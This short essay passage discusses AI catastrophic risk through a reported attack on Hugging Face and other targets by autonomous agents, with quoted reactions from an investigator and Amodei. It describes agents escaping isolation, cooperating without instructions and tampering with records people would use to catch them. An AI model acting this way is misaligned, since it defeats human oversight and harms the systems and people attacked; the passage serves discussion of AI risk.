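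AI has already caused some harm, which provides at least some of the experience that Wiener found missing from unprecedented catastrophes. Wayward agents attacked Hugging Face, and ITPro lists an Australian government website among the other targets of such agents. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

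The break-in at the company shows that several of the steps that might lead to human extinction can happen: agents can escape their isolation, cooperate without instructions and tamper with the records that people would use to catch them. It doesn't prove that extinction is possible, but no one has ever observed even the first step of a strangelet disaster.
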